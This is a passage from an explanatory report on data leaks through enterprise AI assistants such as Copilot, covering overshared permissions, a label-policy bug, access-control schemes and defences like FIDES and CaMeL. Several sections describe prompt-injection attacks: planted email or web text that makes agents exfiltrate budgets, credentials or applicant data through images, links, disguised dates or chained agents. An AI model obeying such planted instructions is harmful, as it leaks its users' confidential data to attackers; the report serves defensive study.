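Patching limits how long the attacker can keep trying. Suppose the attacker plants five emails a day and each has a 0.5% chance of success. Over 100 days, the attacker makes 500 attempts and has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the vendor fixes the flaw after 30 days, the attacker makes only 150 attempts and the chance falls to 53%. Microsoft took between 28 and 109 days to fix the ReLeak chains, and could start only because the researchers had reported them. A patch may also stop just one wording or one way of getting data out, as Måløy found when a reworded version of his attack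 worked again.

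## Who should be able to read what through the assistant?

An assistant can disclose a confidential file without an attacker when an employee asks an ordinary question and has access to a file that nobody meant her to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan with "Don't Share" in its file name and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February.

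Brenda is fictional, but there are reports of real cases. Bhatt and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who devised the meeting-date example, cite a November 2024 news story about customers who discovered that Copilot could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told Fortune of "many cases" in which agents had revealed important information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells software for policing AI agents, and without details of the cases it is hard to tell how serious they were.

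### How access grows wider than anyone intended

Oversharing happens when permissions let more people read a document than its owner intended. It can build up through ordinary office work. For example, a manager saves a salary list on a site the whole company can open, because two colleagues need it that afternoon. A link made for a two-week review still works three years later. People who change departments stay in their old access groups because nobody reviews the membership.

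Inherited permissions are harder to notice. A new folder normally inherits the permissions of its site, so someone who creates a folder for redundancy plans on a project site gives every project member access without choosing to. An administrator can prevent this by giving the folder its own list of readers, but later changes to the site's membership then don't apply to the folder, so a contractor who has left the project may still be able to open it.

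People who have access can also grant it to others. *Beyond the Scope* (2025), a security study of online workspaces where teams edit documents together, found that these products strictly control access to content but are lax about who can share it. It recommends giving collaborators rights over the content but not the power to decide who else can access it.

Most overshared files used to be fairly safe because nobody found them. An employee who wanted to know her colleagues' salaries had to guess where the list was, then open folder after folder. John points out that this effort was often enough to protect such files. Bargury says companies built their permission systems on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". An assistant removes that friction. People can also come across sensitive files without snooping, as Brenda did, because semantic search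 can match a question about next quarter's goals to a restructuring plan.

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested Copilot in spring 2024. In their report on the pilot, *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024) call Copilot a clone of its user, with the same access. They add that it does not distinguish finished, checked documents from drafts, so an employee could learn of a redundancy plan that management has already rejected. They assumed that if something is possible, somebody will do it. Because NTNU has more than 70,000 users, they considered it utopian to rely on measures that depend on users behaving in a certain way.

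The amount of material a typical company exposes is hard to estimate. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) reports that, according to the data security company Concentric AI, Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation among the company's customers in the first half of 2025. That count would include proper uses, such as an HR manager asking Copilot about an HR file. It therefore shows how much sensitive material passes through the assistant, but very little about how much of it reaches the wrong people.

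Independent researchers have measured a related problem, the access that companies give to outside software. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) compared the permissions requested by third-party Microsoft 365 applications with what each application was supposed to do, then inspected the most unusual cases with an LLM and by hand. Many applications requested access across the whole organisation, such as the right to read and change the entire user directory. A company that tidies up its employees' file permissions may leave this access untouched.

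### Repairing permissions

The most direct remedy is to correct the permissions. Microsoft offers reports that list public links, overly large groups, and folders that no longer inherit their site's permissions. Another tool finds sites that are inactive or have no owner, and lets administrators archive them, make them read-only or ask an owner to act.

Software can count how many people can open a file, but it can't determine how many the owner meant to let in. A site with 4,000 readers might hold the canteen menu or a salary list that someone put in the wrong place. Somebody who knows the content has to decide whether the access is right. If a company has 5,000 sites and each needs 15 minutes, reviewing them all once takes 1,250 hours, and employees keep creating new sites in the meantime.

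Making an old site read-only is a quick but partial fix. It stops people from planting new text there, which helps against the poisoning attacks described earlier, but it does not improve confidentiality, because everyone who could read the old files still can.

### Keeping material out of the search

An administrator who can't quickly fix a site's permissions can hide the site from the assistant. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a feature that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot, to every organisation with Copilot licences. This is much faster than reviewing every file, and it restores some of the obscurity that files had before the assistant.

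However, everyone who could open the files before still can, so the oversharing remains. The exclusion also applies to people who should have access, so if a company hides its HR site, the HR team can no longer ask Copilot about the documents on it. Copilot may also still find a copy of the salary list in somebody's email, which is outside the hidden site.

Administrators can also exclude untrusted content. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a preview of such a control in August 2026, more than a year after it fixed EchoLeak. The control stops Copilot from using external emails as source material, and it is off by default. It is close to the separation that Reddy and Gujral called for, and it has the same drawback for people who work with outsiders.

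Excluding content can make answers misleading. An employee who asks for all correspondence about Project X may mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Microsoft has addressed this with a standard message telling users that a policy kept some content out of the answer.

### Labels, and the fault that bypassed them

A sensitivity label marks a document or email as, for example, Confidential. A company can use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules about where such material may go, to keep Copilot from processing anything with a particular label. The employee can still open a labelled email, but its text should never enter Copilot's context. Labels are more precise than hiding whole sites because they apply to single items and stay with an email when it moves between folders.

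On 21 January 2026, customers told Microsoft that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled as confidential despite a data loss prevention policy that forbade it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service notice CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. On 10 February, Microsoft said it was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by 24 February.

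Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* dates the fault from 21 January, but customers first reported it that day, so it may have started earlier. Office365ITPros notes that it then stayed active for a while before Microsoft accepted that the problem was real. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations were affected. It classed the fault as an "advisory", a category that usually indicates limited impact.

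Reports also differ slightly on which emails Copilot could read. Microsoft's statement refers to emails that users had written themselves. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read entire threads in those folders, including incoming messages. This seems likely, since a sent reply often quotes the earlier messages.

A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support page for NHS England, part of the British health service. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that NHS England told the BBC that only the people who wrote the emails had been able to see them and that no patient data had leaked.

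Microsoft made a similar defence, saying the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is probably true, but the policy was meant to keep certain text away from the assistant even when the user could read it. If an attacker had used a planted instruction to take control of Copilot during those weeks, the labelled emails would have been within reach. Summaries also create a risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that people may paste text generated by Copilot somewhere less protected because they don't realise it contains sensitive information.

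The Office365ITPros article describes a simple test of the repaired control. The writer labelled an email about an invented "Project Bunny" as confidential, sent it, and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The article asks how Microsoft's testing missed the fault, given that Sent Items is an obvious folder to check. Companies should not assume that a policy works because the settings page shows it as active, and they can run the same test in every folder and after every major update.

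Nader Henein, an analyst at the research company Gartner, considers mistakes of this kind unavoidable at the current pace of AI development, according to The News International's *Microsoft Copilot bug exposes confidential emails to AI*.

Even a label rule that works correctly protects only what somebody has labelled, and only in software that follows the rule. In May 2026, Microsoft asked several AI tools to summarise SharePoint files and reported that some rival products ignored its DLP policies. Microsoft has an interest in that result, but it is plausible, since nothing forces another company's assistant to apply Microsoft's rules. A company that uses two assistants has to check that both follow its label rules.

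### Expiring access and separate assistants

Expiry dates deal with old links and forgotten guests. If a contractor's access ends on 30 June unless someone renews it, nobody has to remember to remove it. But if renewal takes one click, approval fatigue can set in here too. Expiry can also take effect late, because a synced copy of a file keeps its old permissions until the next sync. Microsoft points out that this applies to SharePoint content in ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise.

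A company can also run separate assistants for separate functions. Only HR staff can use the HR assistant, which searches HR files, while everyone else has a general assistant that searches published policies. Brenda's assistant could then not have retrieved the restructuring plan, even if that file's permissions were wrong. Separation also limits attacks. If the assistant that reads outside email has no connection to the finance store, an outsider's email cannot make it fetch the budget.

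The drawback is that many useful questions involve several departments. A manager planning next year's hiring needs HR, finance and project data, so she would have to consult three assistants and combine the answers herself. The more often this happens, the more demand there will be for one assistant that can read everything. Skipenes and colleagues advise organisations to decide actively which data Copilot may reach.

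### Checking everyone who will read the answer

All of these remedies are based on what the person using the assistant may read. In September 2025, Bhatt and colleagues proposed checking the recipients too. Under their full rule, called participant-aware access control, a document may enter the context only if the person asking and everyone who will receive the output have permission to read it.

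Suppose Alice manages Project X, Charlie is an engineer on her team, and Bob is an outside contractor. The project has four documents:

| | Alice | Charlie | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Steering minutes | Can read | Can read | Cannot read |
| Contract with Bob's firm | Can read | Cannot read | Can read |
| Budget | Can read | Cannot read | Cannot read |

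If Alice asks a question for herself, the assistant may use all four documents. If she asks for a draft email to Charlie, it may use the timetable and the minutes. For an email to Bob, it may use the timetable and the contract. If she writes to Bob and copies in Charlie, it may use only the timetable, because each of the other documents is off limits to Bob, Charlie or both.

If *P* is the set of participants and *A*(*D*) is the set of people on document *D*'s access list, then *D* may enter the context only if everyone in *P* is also in *A*(*D*), written *P* ⊆ *A*(*D*). Adding a participant can therefore only reduce what the assistant may use.

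Ordinary software makes this check before the model receives anything, so Bob cannot get around it by wording his email cleverly. The check would have prevented the meeting-date attack, because the assistant would never have had the revenue figure to hide in a date.

The rule is most limiting when Alice writes to someone outside the company. Suppose she wants to tell Bob that there is enough money for his extra week. The assistant can't use the budget to draft that sentence, even though she is entitled to share the fact. If an email's access list is just its sender and recipients, almost everything in her mailbox that Bob was not copied in on is unavailable too. An assistant that follows the rule strictly may be able to help with little more than grammar when she writes to outsiders.

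Under the exception mentioned earlier, the assistant could use the budget if it asked Alice and she consented. Bhatt and colleagues allow this only if she reviews the draft before it is sent. An assistant that sends emails on its own must leave the budget out.

Consent is a weaker safeguard than the access rule itself. In a user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 95.1% of participants told an AI agent to "always share" in at least one data-sharing decision. Participants often shared too much, although most were cautious with sensitive data, and mistakes by the agent made them reconsider. The assistant should therefore probably ask for consent before each use of a restricted document, with no option to grant permanent access.

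Participant-aware access control would not, by itself, have stopped EchoLeak. In that attack the employee asked a question for herself, so she was the only known recipient, and she was allowed to read everything in the context. The data left through an image request. A stricter version could count the sender of every retrieved email as a participant. That would have kept the budget out of the context, but it would also have prevented Copilot from ever combining an outsider's email with an internal document.

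### Shared documents and group chats

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to documents that several people write together. When Alice asks the assistant to improve a shared report, the software must check that everyone who can read the report is allowed to see material from her other files before adding it. The check doesn't cover people she shares the report with later, who can still read whatever the assistant added.

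Group chats are harder still. *MuPPET* (2026) tests whether an assistant respects privacy in one. The assistant belongs to one member and has private memories about that person's dealings with colleagues, but everyone in the chat can read what it writes. Under the participant rule, those memories could not enter the context unless every member was allowed to see them. The assistant would then have little more information about its owner than any other member has.

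*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats permissions as strict limits. It describes an assistant that weighs the interests of the several people it serves, but may choose only among actions that the access policy allows. The assistant therefore must not show Alice's private data to Bob, however useful that would be to her.

*Harness-MU* (2026) makes access decisions outside the model, but instructs a model to plan the reply to each person. It also warns that a refusal can leak information, for example by naming the one colleague who has access. The design is useful when the assistant has to reply to someone it must refuse. It is less strict than leaving the document out of the model's input, because it relies on the planning model to follow its instructions.

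### Models trained on company documents

Companies can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own documents so that it learns their vocabulary, templates and procedures. The permission check on a search can't protect what the model has learned this way, because the model can use it without opening the file.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on all its documents, including HR's pay policies, and lets every employee use it. An engineer who asks how to negotiate a raise may get advice based on rules he has no permission to read. A paraphrase reveals the policy just as well as a direct quote. Such leaks can happen in normal use, without bad intent.

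Bhatt and colleagues find the usual defences inadequate. Removing names and other personal details from the training data leaves business secrets in place. A data loss prevention (DLP) filter on the output can detect patterns such as card numbers, but it cannot detect whether an answer comes from documents the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model. But a redundancy plan may appear in dozens of related documents, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting them all as a group would make the model too poor to use.

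They propose instead that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document in its training data. For Project X, this gives the company four options:

| Who may use the model | Documents it can learn from | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | All four | 4 |
| Alice and Charlie | Timetable, minutes | 4 |
| Alice and Bob | Timetable, contract | 4 |
| All three | Timetable | 3 |

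Everyone who uses a model must be allowed to read everything it was trained on. A model for the whole organisation can therefore be trained only on documents that everyone may read, and training it on every document might leave only one person who can use it. Each row is what graph theory calls a biclique, which here means a set of people and a set of documents where every person may read every document.

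An administrator who knows who should use the model can select every document that all of those people may read. Otherwise, the software has to look for a good combination of people and documents. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, it collects all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds anyone else who can read all of those documents. It discards combinations with too few people or documents and picks the one with the largest number of people multiplied by documents.

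If the company requires at least two users, the shortcut in this example treats a model for Alice and Charlie as equal to one for Alice and Bob, although the first is clearly more useful to the company. The researchers suggest giving more weight to important people or documents in a later version. Microsoft already uses the shortcut in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

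When an assistant combines a fine-tuned model with search, everyone involved must have permission to read both the training documents and the retrieved ones. If Alice is emailing Bob, who is outside the company, there may be no suitable fine-tuned model. The assistant then has to draft her email with a general-purpose public model, which lacks the company knowledge that fine-tuning would have provided.

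Permissions also change after training. If Alice takes Charlie off the access list for the minutes, the search can exclude the minutes the next time he asks a question, but a model trained on them still contains what it learned. The company would have to stop Charlie from using the model or train a new one. Bhatt and colleagues leave changes to access lists for future work, and they do not measure how much their rule reduces usefulness in a real company.

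They also acknowledge that access lists can be wrong. If someone has opened the salary list to the whole company, every employee passes the check, and both the search and the fine-tuned model may use the list. Organisations therefore still need to fix incorrect permissions when they use participant-aware access control.

### Restriction or detection first?

Bargury doubts that this repair can be finished. In remarks reported by People Matters, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to "a game of Whac-a-Mole", since agents find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He recommends assuming they will find it, and focusing on detecting when they do and reacting fast. In an interview with Cloud Wars, he compares the task to an insider-risk programme, which watches for employees who misuse their access. The first step is to find out which agents touch sensitive data.

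Others would restrict access first. Bhatt and colleagues want deterministic checks at every stage. Skipenes and colleagues tell organisations to fix their own internal practices. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, argued after the labelled-email fault that such tools should be private by default, with users opting in.

That fault supports Bargury to some extent. The companies affected had configured a restriction, and it still failed. They found out because customers noticed answers that Copilot should not have given. The size of the repair job also supports him, because a review taking 1,250 hours would be out of date by the time anyone finished it.

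But detection comes after somebody has read the file. If an alert goes off when Copilot shows Brenda the restructuring plan, the security team can hide the plan from her colleagues, but she has already read the part about February. Responding quickly helps more against an attacker who collects data over several days or an agent that suddenly opens hundreds of unrelated files.

Detecting inappropriate access also takes much of the same information as fixing the permissions that allow it. Brenda had permission to open the plan, so the record of her question looks like normal use. To raise an alert, the monitoring software would need data showing that the plan was only for HR, and a company with that data can correct the permission instead.

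The two sides are closer than Bargury's comparison suggests, since Zenity also sells "hard boundaries", deterministic rules that stop an agent from taking forbidden actions, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Commercial interests may explain some of the difference in emphasis, because Zenity sells monitoring and Microsoft sells tools for managing permissions.

A company should first restrict access to material that would do lasting harm if even one wrong person read it, such as redundancy plans, salaries and merger talks. This is usually a small share of what a company stores. If it is on 50 of the 5,000 sites, reviewing those takes about 12 hours, and the company can rely more on detection for the other sites while it works through them. Knowing which 50 to choose is difficult, but monitoring can help. An alert that Copilot has used a salary list to answer a trainee's question also identifies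 a permission that needs fixing.

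## Which designs still protect data after the assistant has been fooled?

Since nobody can make a model ignore every planted instruction, some designers now assume that an attack will succeed and limit what the assistant can do afterwards. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do. The limits are deterministic controls, so an attacker can't get past them by rewording an email. They also block some actions that employees want.

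### Removing one of three ingredients

The simplest approach is never to give an assistant private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that this is the only way for people who connect their own tools to an assistant to stay safe. He lists more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, in which researchers had demonstrated data theft that relied on this combination. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

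Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, meaning one conversation with a fresh context, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting an email or editing a record as well as sending data out.

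An organisation-wide assistant normally has all three, so the company has to choose which to give up:

| Removed | What employees lose | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Answers that use email from customers, suppliers and contractors | Arrive through a colleague's account, or in text a colleague copied from outside |
| Private data | Nearly everything the company bought the assistant for | Distort answers and misuse any actions the assistant can take |
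| A way out | Remote images, automatic sending, and web searches that use company data | Make answers wrong |

Most companies will find the design in the third row the cheapest to adopt. Meta's example is an email assistant that may write to trusted recipients on its own, but to anyone else only after a person has checked the draft.

An assistant can also give up different capabilities at different stages of a task. Meta suggests that an agent could start with access to the internet but not to private data, then permanently switch off outside communication before it opens internal files. For example, an assistant could look up a supplier's public prices and then compare them with the Project X budget. Any text planted on the supplier's page would still be in the context and could distort the comparison, but the assistant could not send the budget outside.

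### Why neither rule is enough

Meta calls its rule a supplement to ordinary security principles such as least privilege. The rule does not cover false information in an answer or the agent's own mistakes, and it fails if the person supervising the agent approves everything.

It is also easy to miscount the properties that Meta's rule limits. An assistant that only answers questions can still communicate externally. EchoLeak, for example, got data out through an image in an answer. Meta's rule also applies only within a session, and a false memory outlasts the session, so the assistant's memory has to count as untrusted content.

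Both rules also treat private data as a single category, so an assistant that has read one outside email may not send anything without supervision, whether the canteen menu or the merger plans. A rule that distinguishes between them needs a record of where each piece of text came from and who may read it.

### Following one request through its labels

In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, carries those labels over to anything the assistant makes from that data, and checks them before the assistant acts. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s.

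Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, illustrate it with a request to summarise recent emails on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. Suppose Alice makes this request, her manager is called Dana, and the assistant finds three relevant items. The software first gives each one a label:

| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
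| Steering minutes | Alice, Charlie, Dana | Yes |
| Budget | Alice, Dana | Yes |
| Email from Bob, the outside contractor | Alice, Bob | No |

An email's secrecy label can come from its sender and recipients. If Bob writes only to Alice, only the two of them may read the email.

Next, the assistant writes a summary using all three items, and the software works out the summary's label. Only people who may read all three items may read the summary, so the software intersects the three reader lists, {Alice, Charlie, Dana} ∩ {Alice, Dana} ∩ {Alice, Bob}, which leaves only Alice. The summary is also labelled untrusted, because one untrusted source is enough to make it so. These rules are deliberately cautious because the software can't determine which of the three sources influenced a particular sentence.

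The software then applies two rules before the assistant may send anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls them "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action requires the decision to send, and details such as the recipient's address, to come from trusted text. Permitted flow requires every recipient to be allowed to read the data. Information-flow control makes this second check when data is about to leave, whereas participant-aware access control makes a similar check before a document enters the context.

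If Bob's email contains an instruction to send the budget to an outside address, following it would break both rules. Requesting an image from an outside server would also break them if the software treats anything sent to such servers as public. Even if the model is completely fooled, the labels don't change, because the software doesn't rely on the model for them.

Alice's own request also breaks both rules. The assistant read Bob's email before deciding to send the summary, so the decision no longer counts as trusted, and Dana isn't on the list of people who may read that email. The software would have to block the message or ask Alice to approve something she has just requested.

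### FIDES: a planner that doesn't read the mail

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids many of these false alarms by using two models. Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A planner decides which tools to use. It does not normally see untrusted text, because a quarantined model that cannot use tools reads that text instead.

For Alice's request, the planner calls the mail search. The software stores Bob's email in its own memory and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planner then calls the quarantined model to summarise the email, and the software stores the summary under another name. Finally, the planner issues a call to send that summary to Dana. The planner has chosen the action and the recipient without reading any of Bob's email, so the decision counts as trusted.

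The usual policy for sending data requires only one of the two rules to hold, so the message now goes out. Dana couldn't read Bob's email, but Alice asked for her to have the summary, and the software treats that request as a deliberate disclosure. A planted instruction could still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, but it could not add a recipient.

Some requests depend on what an email says. If Alice asks the assistant to create a calendar entry for any meeting request it finds, the planner has to know whether there is one. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to choose the answer, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction. The planner can open the full text if it needs to, but FIDES treats everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted.

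The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, these were the completion rates:

| Setting | No protection | Label checks alone | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
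| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent carried out 152 of the planted tasks. With label checks, neither a simple agent nor FIDES carried out any. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, about as many as against a simple defence that removes tools the task doesn't need. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, and hiding the text mainly recovers some of the usefulness that the checks take away.

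FIDES still reduced the average share of tasks completed across the four settings, from 84% without protection to 50%. Some of those failures were intended, such as banking tasks in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In others, the planner mixed up the names of stored items or made unnecessary calls. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over label checks alone doubled from 8% to 16%.

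The perfect security score also needs qualifying. The benchmark counted a few attacks as successful, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting them by hand. In some cases the policy had blocked the action, and in others the attack had changed only the wording of an answer or had sent a Slack message that the policy allowed. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which guaranteed that the labels were right. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

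### CaMeL: a program written in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, takes the separation further. The planner turns the user's request into a short Python program before the system reads any untrusted data. Alice's program would find the Project X emails, have a quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Dana. Special software then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes each of CaMeL's labels as combining a set of sources with a set of permitted readers.

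In CaMeL, untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new step. If the program creates a calendar entry when an email contains a meeting request, Bob can trigger that branch by asking for a meeting. CaMeL is stricter than FIDES, whose planner may open a stored email and change its plan. This makes CaMeL less suited to requests such as "do whatever is on this list", where nobody can write the steps before reading the list.

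The program also has to use a restricted form of Python. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's agents cannot define their own functions. It proposes that the agent write in Scala instead, a language whose compiler can reject a program before it runs if secret data could escape.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, deterministic defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of the benchmark to test groups of agents that delegate work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

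They also showed that protecting each agent separately leaves a gap. In their demonstration, one agent fetched data on job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction, which the planners of the first two agents never saw. But the second agent put a summary of the data into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, every hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

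Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate on the benchmark to 0.0%. This made the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models. For a company whose assistant hands work to specialised agents, the demonstration is a better guide than the 0.2%, because an attacker would aim for the gap.

### Simpler patterns for mail and documents

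A developer can isolate untrusted text without building a full labelling system. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns, all meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering any harmful action after an agent has read it. They apply three of the patterns to an email and calendar assistant. These include the Dual LLM pattern and writing a program in advance, as in CaMeL.

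The third, plan-then-execute, is the simplest. The assistant fixes its list of actions before it reads anything. If Alice asks it to send today's schedule to Dana, the list has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing Dana. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation can't add a third step, but it can change what the email to Dana says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this pattern to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the assistant can plan most email requests without reading the emails.

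The map-reduce pattern suits large sets of documents. If an employee wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model examines each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software then collects the files marked yes. A hostile file can still end up on the list, but it can't affect how the assistant treats any other file or make the assistant look for something else. The pattern works for sorting and filtering, but less well for questions such as where Project X stands, because the answer depends on reading the documents together.

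The most restrictive pattern, the action selector, lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Text planted in documents can't influence the model because the model never reads them. An IT help desk could use this pattern to direct employees to the right form, but not to summarise documents.

### From research to products

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that earlier tests made these defences look worse than they are. The tests counted a task as failed whenever a protected agent would have needed a person's approval, but compared the results with those of unprotected agents, which in practice ask for approval all the time. The researchers therefore also counted how many approvals each agent needed.

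With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. An agent that asked only when a label check failed needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. Prudentia, a new agent, has access to the labels and policies and tries to plan actions that comply with them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue.

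Prudentia reduces the number of these approvals by letting the user vouch for a whole piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This can undo the protection, because the email may contain white text that the user can't see, whereas she would see each action if she approved them separately. The safety results depend on the assumption that the user would catch an attack.

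Microsoft has started building the idea into products for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub has added experimental label checks to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant, and can attach labels to data from its code repositories. Microsoft has also released prototype software that adds labels to some of the tools agents use to reach Microsoft 365 mail and Teams. A company that builds its own agents can try all of this now, but the announcements do not extend the checks to the standard Microsoft 365 Copilot.

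Other researchers are applying labels to more kinds of agent. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) covers NeuroTaint, which tracks untrusted influence through models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether that influence has reached the sensitive details of an action. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that use a web browser.

### Closing the ways out

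Controls on outgoing data are useful even without labels. Under the strictest controls, the application does not load remote images in an answer and shows outside links as plain text. Employees lose some illustrations and have to copy an address to visit it.

A less drastic rule restricts addresses according to who wrote them. For an agent that browses the web, Meta suggests allowing only addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that the agent has built itself. An assistant could then still link to the steering minutes, because the search system supplies that address, but it couldn't add the budget figure to the end of the address.

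Microsoft suggests treating links to any server that isn't on an allow-list as public channels. Allow-lists are weaker than they look, though, because services on the list can also relay data, as they did in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Any service that will fetch an address the requester chooses should therefore count as a public channel, even if it belongs to the vendor. Customers can't check every Microsoft or Google service for this behaviour, so the vendors have to do most of the work.

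Rules about displaying answers also fail to stop leaks through the assistant's other connections. Willison describes a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which hidden text on a web page got the agent to collect login details and leak them by visiting a hostile site with its own browser. The leak didn't depend on anything shown on the user's screen, so every tool that can make a network request needs its own restriction.

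Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running an assistant's code in a sandbox with only the connections the task needs, and they see no loss of usefulness from doing so. Code that totals a spreadsheet, for example, needs no connections. But ReLeak and ChatMate both got out of Copilot's sandbox, so the machine that runs the sandbox should have its own limits on outgoing traffic. A sandbox also can't stop data from leaving in its intended output, such as a chart that the employee then sends to someone.

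The last way data can leave the company is in messages the assistant sends. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn against requiring approval only for messages to outsiders. A message to a colleague doesn't take data out of the company, but planted text could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, and the request would come from a genuine account.

Labels can make approval requests rarer and more informative. Microsoft's prototype for Teams compares the members of a channel with the people who may read the message. If every member may read it, the software sends it. If some may not, and untrusted text may have influenced the decision to send it, the software prompts the user for approval and identifies the people who would gain access. Users can judge "This will show the budget to Bob" much more easily than "Allow this message?"

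### What can still go wrong

An attacker can hide data in output that the system allows. Suppose Alice asks for a reply to Bob's email, as in the meeting-date example. The planner never reads the email, so the decision to reply is Alice's. But the quarantined model does read it, and the hidden instruction may lead the model to write the revenue figure as a date. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar attack that hides data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Software can remove those characters, which even a careful reviewer would miss, but it can't remove every date.

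The draft keeps its label even when the figure is disguised as "7th May". Because the draft used the revenue file, Bob is not among its permitted readers. If the policy requires only one of the two rules to hold, the software sends the reply because Alice asked for it, and the figure leaks. If both must hold, the software blocks the reply, but it also blocks Alice's summary for Dana. A company has to decide which of these errors it prefers for each kind of message.

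Restricted answers also leak data, but more slowly. Thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility among about a billion, so a designer also has to limit how many answers a planner may request.

An outsider may learn something secret from the assistant's actions. If the assistant replies to Bob only when a merger is going ahead, Bob can infer the merger from getting a reply, whatever the text says. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak, as well as leaks through timing. A guarantee against such indirect leaks would stop the assistant from taking almost any visible action after reading something secret.

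Labels also don't stop a planted memo from putting the wrong bank details into an answer. The software could warn Alice that the answer relies on an untrusted source, but most answers that use outside email would carry the same warning.

All these guarantees assume that the labels are right. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so a single oversight removes the protection without an error message. Microsoft says it is considering stricter defaults. GitHub labels everything in a private repository as trusted. If an office assistant applied that rule to internal documents, it would trust the infected reports that spread Måløy's worm, because colleagues had saved them. Labelling a document by everyone who could have edited it would be safer, but a file shared with one guest would then be untrusted.

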